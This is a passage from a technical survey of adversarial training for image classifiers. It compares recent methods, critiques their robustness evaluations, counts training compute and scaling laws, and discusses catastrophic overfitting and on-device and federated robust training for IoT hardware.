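The CA-AT method compares the directions of the clean gradient g_c and the adversarial gradient g_a at every update. If the cosine of the angle between them is above a chosen threshold γ, such as 0.8, the update uses g_c alone. Otherwise, it adds just enough of g_c to g_a to raise the cosine between the result and g_c to γ. For example, if g_c = (1, 0) and g_a = (0, 1), the cosine is 0. With γ = 0.8, the update direction is g_a + 1.33 g_c = (1.33, 1), whose cosine with g_c is 0.8.

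Xue and colleagues motivate this with the extreme case g_a = −g_c, where a plain sum is zero and training stops. They say that CA-AT avoids this, but in this case their formula also adds exactly one g_c to g_a, which gives zero. The two gradients are unlikely to be exactly opposite in a large network, so this flaw matters more for the explanation than for the results.

The reported gains are very large. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had 86.6% clean accuracy with γ = 0.8, compared with 82.4% for an equal mix of the two losses. Both networks were trained at ε = 8/255, and the next table gives their accuracy at ε = 8/255 and 32/255.

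| Attack | Equal mix, 8/255 | Equal mix, 32/255 | CA-AT, 8/255 | CA-AT, 32/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 47.0% | 38.8% | 74.4% | 70.3% |
| AutoPGD | 40.0% | 15.9% | 63.0% | 44.6% |
| FAB | 80.9% | 68.4% | 81.8% | 64.0% |

These figures give good reason to doubt the tests. A budget of 32/255 lets the attacker move every pixel value by about an eighth of the full range, yet CA-AT's accuracy under PGD falls by only four points. AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, finds many adversarial examples that PGD misses. FAB barely lowers the accuracy of the equal-mix network, although AutoPGD cuts it in half. The attacks were therefore probably too weak, and CA-AT may have made the gradients less useful to them.

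The large CIFAR-10 gain is unconfirmed because the comparison does not include AutoAttack. AutoAttack contains versions of AutoPGD, so its result for CA-AT could be well below 63.0%. Even 63.0% would be far above the 49% to 50% that other methods reach with a ResNet-18 and no extra data. Xue and colleagues do plot AutoAttack results for CIFAR-100, where they describe the improvement as more limited. The AR-AT experiments are another reason for caution, because removing a related conflict there did not improve accuracy on its own.

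### Letting representations change

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) questions how much the training images nearest the decision boundary contribute to robustness. In PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the researchers picked out images that the network classified correctly but that an attack could make it misclassify with a budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual one. They then reduced the training perturbations on those images to 0.8/255 or to zero.

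Robust accuracy hardly changed, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations on the other images greatly reduced robustness. These results agree with Liang and colleagues' choice of smaller budgets for fragile inputs, and are evidence against methods that give those inputs more weight.

The size of the two groups weakens the comparison. In Wang and Liu's measurements, PGD-20 flipped about 32% of the test images that a PGD-trained ResNet-18 had classified correctly. If the margins of the flipped images were spread evenly up to 8/255, only about 3% of the correctly classified images would have margins below 0.8/255. Treating so few images differently could not change robust accuracy much.

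Wang and colleagues conclude that a network should not ignore all perturbations as noise. They define a target called robust alignment, in which the hidden representation changes in proportion to the perturbation but the final label must stay the same. If x′ is the adversarial version of x, the input halfway between them should have a representation halfway between theirs at every layer. RPAT, described in the previous section, applies a similar requirement to the scores.

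To reach this target, their training method, RAAT, uses a small fixed budget for images near the boundary. It also makes two differently cropped or flipped versions of each image, attacks both, and blends the attacked versions. The model is trained so that its prediction on the blend matches the same blend of its predictions on the two unattacked versions. Wang and colleagues report better clean and robust accuracy than four common baselines on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The boundary experiment supports only the smaller budgets. The blending term should be tested separately by comparing AutoAttack results with and without it, because smoother predictions between inputs can also make gradient attacks less effective without making the model more robust.

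AR-AT and robust alignment have nearly opposite aims, since AR-AT pulls the attacked representation back to the clean one. Waseda and colleagues' own measurements suggest that keeping the representation completely stable is not the right goal. With the plain penalty, the cosine similarity between clean and attacked representations was 0.9985, but accuracy was the worst of their versions except the one that only held z constant. Similarity was lower with AR-AT (0.945) and LBGAT (0.924), and both classified better.

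### Dummy classes

Another approach, from 2024, gives every class a second, "dummy" version, so a ten-class network has twenty outputs. During training, clean images keep their ordinary labels, while adversarial examples that are hard to fit can be assigned to the dummy version of the right class. In use, an answer of "dummy cat" counts as "cat". The network no longer has to give a clean cat and a heavily perturbed one the same output, which should make clean images easier to classify.

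The merged classifier is still a ten-class classifier, so limits such as the one in the Gaussian example fully apply to it, and any gain has to come from easier training.

AutoAttack can overstate robustness if it runs on the twenty raw outputs. Suppose a cat image scores 4 for "cat", 1 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog". An ordinary attack lowers the "cat" score and may stop when "dummy cat" has the highest score, which the merged classifier still counts as correct. A better attack would lower both cat scores together until "dog" has the highest score.

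An attack on a dummy-class model should run on ten merged scores, each combining the two scores for one class. Taking the larger score of each pair is not ideal, because the gradient then reflects only one of the two. Adding their exponentials and taking the logarithm makes the gradient reflect both. An AutoAttack figure for a dummy-class model is convincing only if the attack targeted both versions of the true class.

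### Mixing a robust and a standard classifier

The last approach leaves training alone and combines two finished models. If p_s(x) and p_r(x) are the class probabilities from a standard and a robust classifier, the mixture is

p(x) = (1 − α) · p_s(x) + α · p_r(x)

The weight α sets the balance, and an operator can change it without retraining.

In the worst case, an attacker controls the standard classifier completely and makes it give 100% to a wrong class. The mixture still answers correctly if the robust classifier's probability for the true class leads its next-highest probability by more than (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.8, the lead must be above 0.25, so 60% against 30% is enough. The threshold falls to about 0.11 with α = 0.9, while no lead is large enough with α = 0.5 or less.

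The same threshold determines the benefit on clean inputs. When the standard classifier is fully confident in the right class, the mixture outputs that class even if the robust classifier scores a wrong one higher, provided the gap is less than 0.25. The mixture therefore corrects the robust classifier's low-confidence mistakes on clean inputs, but may lose some of its low-confidence correct answers under attack. It works well if the robust classifier is usually more confident in its correct answers under attack than in its mistakes on clean data. An operator can count both groups of low-confidence answers on validation data before deciding.

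The count on attacked inputs requires an attack that reduces the robust model's lead as far as possible, because an attack that stops once the label changes will miss inputs on which the lead has only become small.

AutoAttack has to run on the mixture's combined output, because the robust classifier's own AutoAttack result does not carry over to the mixture, and neither do adversarial examples computed on one classifier alone. Even then, the attack may miss adversarial examples, because a standard classifier that is almost certain of its answer gives very small gradients. Attacking the two classifiers' scores directly, before their conversion to probabilities, avoids some of this problem.

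Unlike the other methods here, a mixture also needs extra memory and computation after training, because the device has to store two networks and run both for every decision. This may be acceptable on a gateway but is a heavy load for a microcontroller.

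## How much computation it takes and how to use less

Sweeping β over five values, as in the previous section, takes about 45 times as much computation as one standard training run. Nearly all of the extra computation comes from the attack inside the training loop. Other methods reduce it by running fewer attack steps or using each gradient twice.

### Counting forward and backward passes

A forward pass computes the class scores from an input. A backward pass computes gradients by working back through the layers from the loss. Standard training needs one of each per batch, and PGD-K adds K more of each. With K = 10, that makes 11 of each instead of one, so adversarial training should take 11 times as much computation.

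*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives the figure as 9. At each layer, a full backward pass computes one gradient for the layer's weights and another for its input, and each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. A standard training step therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes. An attack step takes about as much as two, because an attack changes only the input and can skip the weight gradients.

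Their loop uses the TRADES loss, which adds computation. Ten attack steps take as much computation as 20 forward passes, and the attack needs one more pass for the clean scores. The loss then takes two forward passes, one clean and one attacked, and the backward pass through both is equivalent to four more. The total is 27, nine times the three needed for standard training. The table lists totals for other methods, counted the same way.

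| Training method | Attack | Weight update | Total, in forward passes | Relative to standard training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| FGSM | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1.7 |
| PGD-7 | 14 | 3 | 17 | 5.7 |
| PGD-10 | 20 | 3 | 23 | 7.7 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 21 | 6 | 27 | 9 |

PGD-10 adversarial training takes 11 times the computation of standard training if the code computes the weight gradients at every attack step and then discards them. Computing only the input gradient at those steps reduces this to 7.7 times without changing the result.

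### Time, memory and energy

More operations usually take more time, but not more memory. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) trained the same networks with more than 20 methods on the same 100-epoch schedule. On CIFAR-10, PGD training took 116 minutes and FGSM training took 33. Peak memory was almost identical, at 1.30 GB for PGD and 1.39 GB for FGSM.

Most of the memory used in training stores each layer's intermediate results, which the backward pass needs. The attack steps run one after another, so each can overwrite the previous step's intermediate results, and only the perturbation δ carries over. Peak memory depends on the largest step, which is usually the weight update. TRADES uses more memory because its weight update stores the intermediate results for the clean and attacked inputs at the same time.

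Some fast methods save time by using more memory. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from perturbations found earlier in training, so it has to store them. Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 training images of 64 × 64 × 3 values, and storing one perturbation per image takes 4.9 GB at four bytes per value. Pan and Yao measured peak memory use of 18.6 GB for FGSM-PGI on this dataset, compared with 4.6 GB for FGSM training.

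Pan and Yao did not measure energy use, but a GPU drawing a steady 250 W would use about 0.48 kWh for their PGD run and 0.14 kWh for their FGSM run. Real power draw varies with how busy the chip is, so a shorter run does not always reduce energy use in proportion.

### What more compute buys

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far larger models and more data could raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The images came from seven generator settings, whose quality ranged from an FID of 35.5 to 1.65. FID measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, and is zero when they match perfectly.

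They then fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict the loss from the size of the model and the dataset. One of them is

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A larger model shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but neither affects E′. The exponents are nearly equal, at α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. The values of B′ and E′ depend on data quality:

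B′ = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28 and E′ = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

Another fitted line converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L.

Their largest model, which can be used to test the formula, had 366 million parameters and trained on real images mixed with 500 million synthetic ones, some of them repeated. With A = 6.69 and an FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. Their sum is 0.695, which converts to a predicted accuracy of 73.7%. The model reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, with 93.68% clean accuracy. AutoAttack usually gives a result about a point lower than the 40-step attack, so the model did slightly better than predicted.

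Training it took more than 10²¹ floating-point operations. That is about 7,822 × N × D, compared with the usual estimate of 6 × N × D for a language model. The 27 forward passes account for a factor of nine in the difference. The rest comes from convolution, which applies each weight at an average of about 145 positions in the image in these networks.

The best use of a compute budget depends on data quality. With good synthetic images, the model and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for roughly three times as many parameters and images. With the worst images, most of the extra compute should go into a larger model. By these rules, the previous record holder, at 70.7%, had too large a model and too little data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a model less than a third the size and reached 71.6%.

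If a model will run on weak hardware, it can be worth making it smaller than the compute-optimal size. The fitted law predicts that a model half that size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training compute, by training on about 2.2 times as many images.

The formula also predicts small gains from further scaling. Ten times the compute of the 73.71% model, with the same image quality, would add about 2.4 points. An unlimited model and dataset at that quality would level off near 84%, and perfect synthetic images would raise the limit to about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data, or 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre GPUs. These are long extrapolations, since no model in the study came close to 80%.

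### Images whose labels no longer fit

To find out why the curve might stop at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three members of the team classified the attacked images and then the originals. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that can also process images, classified the attacked ones.

Assuming that people would correctly classify the 7,371 images that the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues called 727 of the images invalid because their labels no longer fit. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four classifiers gave the right label or one person gave it with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the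 network. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

The match between the predicted limit and human accuracy is less striking than it looks. A human accuracy of 90.5% overall implies about 64% on the 2,629 difficult images. People scored about 25 points higher on the original versions of those images, so they got roughly one in nine wrong even without an attack. Those errors account for about 3 of the 9.5 points by which human accuracy falls short of 100%. The study also had few participants, and they knew the dataset well. But it shows that a budget of 8/255 can change what a 32 × 32 picture appears to show, so 100% accuracy is the wrong target for this benchmark.

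### What later work has added or disputed

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, raised the same model's AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% without retraining it. They ran the training set through the network once and recorded the mean and standard deviation of each channel (one group of internal features) before every activation function. The modified network replaces any value close to its channel's mean with the mean itself, which blocks small variations that an attacker could use. They searched over how close a value must be to be replaced and found a setting that leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged.

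According to the scaling law, a gain of this size would otherwise take several times as much training compute. But the gradient is zero inside the blocked band, so part of the gain may come from making gradient attacks less effective. AutoAttack includes one attack that uses no gradients, which reduces this concern but doesn't settle it. *VanillaBench* (2026) still lists this model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, two years after its release.

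Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, question what the gains from synthetic data mean. They found that large synthetic datasets contain images very similar to test images, much more so than the original training images are. The test images with the closest synthetic matches also benefited most. Training on only the most similar 1% of the synthetic images could make a model about as robust as training on all of them.

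If extra images help partly because some of them nearly duplicate test images, the scaling law also overstates how much robustness on new photographs would improve with more data. The 1% result can't be used to save compute, because selecting those images requires the test set. Testing the large models on newly collected photographs would show how much of the gain carries over to new images.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much adversarial training spam classifiers of different sizes needed before a strong attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The number of training examples needed fell with model size N as N^−0.42, so a model ten times as large needs only 38% as many examples. But if the compute per example grows in proportion to N, the larger model still uses 3.8 times as much compute in total. No model reached the target when trained with a weaker attack to save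 compute.

### Using each gradient twice

Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, gets the input gradient for the attack and the weight gradient for the update from a single backward pass:

1. Add the current perturbation δ to a batch and run one forward and one full backward pass.
2. Use the weight gradient to update the weights.
3. Use the input gradient to take a signed step in δ, and cut δ back to the budget.
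4. Repeat on the same batch until it has had m passes, then carry δ over to the next batch.

The method also divides the number of epochs by m. With m = 8, a schedule of 96 epochs becomes 12 passes through the data, with eight updates on each batch. The total number of weight updates and the total number of forward and backward passes both match standard training. However, each perturbation is one weight update out of date, and the network trains on the same images several times in a row.

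In Pan and Yao's tests, Free training took 33 minutes on CIFAR-10, about as long as FGSM training. It reached 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, six percentage points below PGD training with weight averaging.

### A single step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in 2020 that FGSM training could work much better with a random start. Their method, FGSM-RS, draws δ at random within the budget, takes one signed step and clips the result to the budget before the weight update. By the count above, it takes 1.7 times as much computation as standard training.

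With the usual step size of 1.25ε, the random start also makes the attack slightly weaker. About 62% of the features end at the edge of the budget, and the average change is 0.86ε, compared with ε for plain FGSM. N-FGSM, a later refinement, draws its noise from a range wider than the budget and doesn't clip the result. LIET, another refinement from 2025, removes label information to address the risk that a network learns to predict the label from the perturbation itself.

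### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can fail suddenly. In a run described in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% validation accuracy under PGD-10 in one epoch, though it still resisted FGSM. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* contrasts this kind of collapse with robust overfitting, in which robustness declines gradually.

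The researchers repeated the training and saved the weights much more often. The collapse took only about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch. The table shows two sets of weights saved 100 batches apart.

| Measure | Before the collapse | 100 batches later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD-10 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

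The result in the last row explains the other two. Once the training attack perturbs inputs in a direction unrelated to the model's real weakness, it no longer finds adversarial examples. The model then trains on inputs that are harmless in practice, so its clean accuracy rises.

The collapse in robustness can't be detected from the training loss. The researchers moved the weights in small steps along a straight line from the weights' running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The loss changed by at most 7.5% along the way, while PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69–77% relative to its starting value. Because the loss changes so little, gradient descent barely moves the weights back towards the robust average.

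One early sign of the collapse was a fall in the cosine between the attack directions, which began 200 to 300 batches (less than one epoch) beforehand. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes another sign, "abnormal" adversarial examples, on which the attack step lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few of these appear before the collapse and show that the loss surface already bends too much within the perturbation budget for a single gradient to be reliable.

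### Checking for it during training

A check with PGD can detect the collapse within an epoch:

1. Before training, set aside about 1,000 training images.
2. After every epoch, measure accuracy on them under both PGD-10 and FGSM, and save a checkpoint.
3. Pause the run if PGD-10 accuracy falls more than eight points below its best so far.
4. Return to the last good checkpoint and change the training method or its settings before continuing.

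The eight-point threshold comes from the weight-drift study. Over 600 epochs of healthy runs, PGD-10 accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first bad epoch of every collapse it was at least 9.6 points below. Another network or dataset may need a different threshold. Robust overfitting can also cause a fall of eight points, but it does so over many epochs and without high FGSM accuracy.

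Running the check with PGD-10 on 1,000 images takes about 21,000 forward passes, counted per image. An epoch of single-step training on the other 49,000 CIFAR-10 images takes 245,000, so the check adds about 9%. Using 250 images reduces this to about 2%. A collapse of 40 points would still be obvious with 250 images, but a threshold of eight points would cause more false alarms.

Reducing the number of attack steps is a bad way to save computation. During the collapse in the weight-drift study, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while accuracy under a ten-step attack fell towards zero.

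### Remedies and what they cost

GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, reduces the bending directly. It adds a penalty that grows with the angle between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. If the two gradients stay aligned, one attack step gives nearly the same result as several. But the penalty is computed from gradients, so the weight update has to differentiate through them, which is slow.

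The table gives some of Pan and Yao's results for a ResNet-18 with ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs. Times and memory are for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Minutes | Peak memory | Clean, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | 116 | 1.3 GB | 85.4% | 44.3% | 21.4% |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 117 | 1.4 GB | 82.4% | 50.5% | 26.9% |
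| Free | 33 | 1.4 GB | 75.2% | 44.3% | 21.8% |
| FGSM | 33 | 1.4 GB | 69.2% | 37.3% | 16.6% |
| FGSM-RS | 32 | 1.4 GB | 77.7% | 43.1% | 21.4% |
| N-FGSM | 32 | 1.4 GB | 78.6% | 47.8% | 24.9% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 30 | 2.0 GB | 80.5% | 48.6% | 26.2% |
| GradAlign | 94 | 2.0 GB | 79.4% | 48.0% | 25.4% |
| FGSM-PGI | 44 | 2.5 GB | 79.7% | 49.9% | 26.3% |
| LIET | 43 | 1.4 GB | 80.7% | 50.0% | 26.6% |
| NuAT | 49 | 1.9 GB | 81.0% | 50.1% | 14.4% |

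Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or beat PGD training. The results clearly support this for PGD training without weight averaging (the top row), but averaging improves PGD training by six points and adds almost no training time. LIET takes 37% as long as the averaged version and comes within about half a point of it on both datasets. Pan and Yao also helped to develop LIET, so an independent comparison would be useful.

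Plain FGSM reaches 37.3% because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD-10. In the weight-drift study, which used the same training setup, FGSM training collapsed around epoch 20 of 100. The networks in the FGSM row were probably saved before the collapse, which would also explain their low clean accuracy.

GradAlign no longer looks worthwhile. N-FGSM comes within half a percentage point of it on both datasets in a third of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took ten hours, two hours longer than PGD training, which it is meant to replace. It reached 17.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 19.8% for PGD with weight averaging.

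Some methods are also less reliable than their averages suggest. FGSM-RS had a standard deviation of 5.3 points between CIFAR-10 runs, so a random start does not reliably prevent collapse. NuAT, which penalises differences between a batch's clean and attacked scores, works well on CIFAR-10 but fails on CIFAR-100. A method that suppresses abnormal adversarial examples consistently reached 47.4% on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet it averaged 8.7% with a standard deviation of 11.7 points. Several remedies from 2025 and 2026 have not yet been tested in the same comparison. *SORA* (2026) describes one from 2025 that sets the attack's step size for each image based on how closely the starting noise matches the gradient direction.

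### Resetting the weights after a collapse

The weight-drift study proposes repairing a collapse after it happens instead of preventing it. The method uses the running average of the weights, which changes too slowly to follow a sudden collapse. In the FGSM run above, the average kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 while the current weights failed. The method therefore runs the validation check after every epoch and replaces the current weights with the average if accuracy has dropped by more than eight points.

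The researchers combined this reset with a single-step method that penalises differences between clean and attacked scores. Four runs on CIFAR-10 averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, matching PGD training with weight averaging. On CIFAR-100, the method reached 27.15%, slightly above PGD's 26.90%. Each run took 63 minutes, about half as long as PGD training but longer than LIET, because the penalties need an extra forward pass on the clean images.

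The evidence for the reset is weaker than these averages suggest. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without it and none of four collapsed with it, but it was triggered in only one of those four, so it cannot have prevented a collapse in the other three. It was never triggered on CIFAR-100, so the accuracy there comes from the underlying training method. The researchers calculate that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

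The result depends heavily on when the reset happens. In the run that needed it, an eight-point threshold led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.6%. A ten-point threshold triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average was already partly damaged, and the run ended at 7.9%. The reset also failed to save plain FGSM training, because its average eventually drifts too. One collapsed run kept a high PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images while losing its robustness on the test set, so the final model still needs a stronger test.

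An unstable method loses most of its speed advantage if it has to run several times, so estimates of training time should account for the risk of collapse. In Pan and Yao's setup, running FGSM-RS three times and using validation accuracy to choose which run to keep takes 95 minutes, only about a fifth less than a single PGD run.

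## Training on IoT devices themselves

Adversarial training with ten attack steps takes about 8 to 11 times as much computation as standard training. This means a longer run and a larger electricity bill on a server, but on an IoT device it can drain the battery or take so long that conditions have changed again before the new model is ready.

### When the device has to do the training

Some data cannot leave the device, such as camera footage from a home or traffic from a factory network. A model trained elsewhere can also lose accuracy when conditions change after installation, for example when someone moves a camera or connects new machines. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) gives privacy, less communication and lower system cost as reasons for adapting models on the device instead of in the cloud.

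A small model downloads much faster than its training data uploads, so a poor connection forces training onto the device only if the server needs a lot of data from it. At 1,000 bits per second, the smallest detector that Hakim and colleagues built (4.7 KB) downloads in 38 seconds. Uploading 10,000 traffic records, each with 16 four-byte features, takes 85 minutes.

If the server already has representative data, it can do all the adversarial training and send out the finished weights. *Recti-Q* (2026) makes later updates smaller by leaving the main network on the device and sending only an adapter for its final layer. An adapter of rank r has about r(d + C) weights, where d is the number of features and C the number of classes. With r = 8, d = 2,048 and C = 1,000, that is 24,384 weights instead of about two million for the whole layer. The tests used corrupted images and images in unfamiliar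 styles, so they do not show whether such a small update could restore robustness to attacks.

Training can also be split, with adversarial training on the server and a light adjustment on the device. *Benchmarking Test-Time Unsupervised Deep Neural Network Adaptation on Edge Devices* (2022) compares two such adjustments on three edge devices. Both change only the batch-normalization layers of robustly trained networks. This benchmark also uses corrupted images, not adversarial ones.

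### Where the memory goes

When a device only runs a model, it can discard each layer's output as soon as the next layer has used it, but during training it has to store these outputs, called activations, for every input in the batch.

*FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the memory needed to train each part of VGG16, a 16-layer image network, with batches of 64 CIFAR-10 images. The first two layers need 55.8 MB, although their weights take up only about 0.15 MB. Each of these layers outputs 64 × 32 × 32 values per image, or 16.8 MB per batch at four bytes per value. A few arrays of this size account for nearly all the memory.

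Layers 11 and 12 need a similar amount of memory, 59.3 MB, but mostly for their weights. Training stores each of their 4.7 million weights along with a gradient and a momentum value, which takes 57 MB in total. A smaller batch therefore saves a lot of memory in the early layers but almost none in the late ones.

The attack steps add little to peak memory. Adversarial training needs more mainly because a robust network has to be larger.

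In *Characterizing the Performance of Accelerated Jetson Edge Devices*, Prashanthi S.K, Kesanapalli and Simmhan (2022) ran standard training on NVIDIA's Jetson boards. The weights of a ResNet-18 take up 47 MB, but training it in batches of 16 ran out of memory on both the 4 GB Nano and the 8 GB Xavier NX. The CPU and GPU share memory on these boards, so the operating system and the data-loading programs also use some of it.

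Better methods can reduce the memory needed for retraining. Rajagopal and Bouganis (2022), in *Low-Cost On-device Partial Domain Adaptation (LoCO-PDA)*, report using up to 15.1 times less on a Jetson TX2, but for standard rather than adversarial retraining.

### Slow storage, heat and power

Slow storage can delay training because the GPU has to wait for data to load. When Prashanthi S.K and colleagues trained MobileNet, a small image network, on a Jetson AGX Xavier, the GPU waited 306 seconds per epoch for data from a solid-state drive, 485 for an SD card and 741 for a hard disk. When the board kept the data in memory and prepared batches in the background, the wait fell to about 13 seconds with all three. This delay should matter less in adversarial training, which loads each batch once and then spends much longer computing on it.

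The second delay comes from swapping. If the network does not fit in memory, the device must move weights and activations to and from storage during every pass, and PGD-10 training makes 11 forward and 11 backward passes per batch. Suppose VGG16 needs 302 MB and the device has 60 MB free. At 1.5 GB per second, moving the other 242 MB takes 0.16 seconds per pass, or 3.5 seconds per batch over all 22 passes. The calculations would take less than a second per batch at the rated speed of a Jetson TX2.

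Heat becomes a problem because training keeps the processor busy for a long time. A chip that gets too hot slows itself down, which prolongs training. Prashanthi S.K and colleagues set the fans to maximum speed to prevent this slowdown. A sealed sensor housing usually has no fan, so the same chip would probably train more slowly there.

Training can use less energy even when it draws more power. Preparing batches in the background raised the boards' power draw but cut MobileNet's energy per epoch on the Xavier NX by 39%, because each epoch finished sooner.

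### An illustrative energy budget

The values in the table below are calculated, not measured. The calculation assumes that standard retraining takes ten minutes at a steady 10 W, the peak power of a Jetson Nano, and that training time grows in proportion to the amount of computation.

| Training | Computation | Time | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 1 | 10 minutes | 6 kJ |
| Single-step adversarial | 1.7 | 17 minutes | 10 kJ |
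| PGD-10, attack computes input gradients only | 8 | 80 minutes | 48 kJ |
| TRADES, ten attack steps | 9 | 90 minutes | 54 kJ |
| PGD-10, attack also computes unused weight gradients | 11 | 110 minutes | 66 kJ |

A 3,000 mAh lithium-ion cell at 3.7 V stores about 40 kJ. That is enough for six standard retrainings or three single-step adversarial ones, but not for one with ten attack steps. Memory swapping or overheating would lengthen training, and the energy figures exclude consumption by the rest of the device.

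### Adversarial retraining on Jetson boards

In *RobustDA*, Guo, Zuo and colleagues (2024) studied image classifiers that have to keep adapting on the device. In their main example, a digit classifier has 97.59% clean and 88.46% robust accuracy when it is sent from the cloud to the device. It then has to adapt to 30 new domains, which are sets of images that differ from its training data. The new images have no labels, and the device may have only about ten minutes to retrain for each domain.

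Tent, a common adaptation method, is fast because it adjusts only the scale and shift settings in the batch-normalization layers. Adversarial retraining without labels took 17.45 to 134.68 times as long. These ratios are far above 11 because Tent does much less work than ordinary retraining. Adversarial retraining would fit into ten minutes only if Tent took no more than 34 seconds at the lower ratio, or under 5 seconds at the higher one. The example uses a Jetson AGX Xavier, but the text does not link the ratios to a particular board.

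Adding adversarial training to an adaptation method also lowered clean accuracy, from 81.38% to 75.90% in one case. RobustDA tries to solve both problems with low-rank adapters. It freezes a layer's weight matrix W₀, of size d × h, and trains two thin matrices beside it:

W = W₀ + BA, where B is d × r and A is r × h

For a 256 × 256 matrix with r = 4, the adapter has 2,048 weights instead of 65,536. One set of adapters stores what the network has learned about resisting attacks, and each new domain gets a set of its own. Retraining for a new domain works as follows:

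1. Add a new domain adapter to each layer and freeze the original weights and the older domain adapters.
2. Switch off the robustness adapter, combine the domain adapters so that the predictions are as confident as possible, and use this temporary model to label the new images.
3. Keep only images whose label has a high probability, such as 95% or more, and attack them with PGD-10.
4. Train the new domain adapter and the robustness adapter on the attacked images. One penalty discourages overlap with the older adapters, and a second loss term brings the new images' internal features closer to those of the original training data.
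5. Add the adapters into the original weights, so that the finished model runs no more slowly than before.

RobustDA also keeps a small pool of images whose loss rises least under attack. The second loss term uses them as reference points because they are probably far from the decision boundary.

*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) had already used separate adapters for clean and adversarial images. Its finished model runs in either a clean or a robust mode, whereas RobustDA merges its adapters into one model.

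Guo and colleagues timed retraining on two boards, with VGG-11 and a small WideResNet. They compared RobustDA with other robust adaptation methods, running each until it reached a similar robust accuracy.

| Board | Memory | Batch size | Average speed-up | Average memory saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jetson AGX Xavier | 32 GB | 100 | 2.93 times | 79 MB |
| Jetson Nano | 4 GB | 20 | 5.42 times | 35 MB |

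They report an overall average speed-up of 4.09 times, but do not report energy use. If that speed-up applied evenly to the earlier ratios, RobustDA would still take about 4 to 33 times as long as Tent. The memory saving is small because the adapters mainly reduce the number of weights to update, which were a minor part of the total in these networks.

RobustDA raised robust accuracy by 11.41% and clean accuracy by 6.34% on average compared with 14 other methods. Some of those methods have no defence against attacks, so beating them on robustness is not difficult. The unchanged cloud-trained model is a more useful comparison. RobustDA's robust accuracy was 13.89% higher than that model's on average over several attacks, so retraining on the device helped.

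However, it did not restore the original robustness. On average across the new domains, the WideResNet correctly classified 81.49% of clean images and 47.26% of attacked images. Guo and colleagues ran each attack separately. AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of its attacks succeeds, so it would probably give a lower accuracy on attacked images.

Attackers can also exploit the labels a device assigns to its own training data. The probability threshold removes uncertain labels, but an attacker's input can get a wrong label with high confidence. If the device collects such inputs during use, they act like poisoned training data.

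### Sharing the training among many devices

One device may have too little data to train a good model. Federated learning trains a shared model across many devices, with a server averaging the weights they send back after each round. In federated adversarial training, each device also generates adversarial examples and trains on them.

The simplest way to spare weak devices is to let them do standard training while stronger ones train adversarially. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FADE*, tested this with 100 simulated devices. They then tried splitting the network into modules of a few layers each, so that a weak device trains only one module adversarially in each round. Each module has a small extra output layer, which lets the device compute a loss without running the rest of the network. The server averages each layer over the devices that trained it. These are their results for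 VGG-11 on CIFAR-10:

| What the devices train | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
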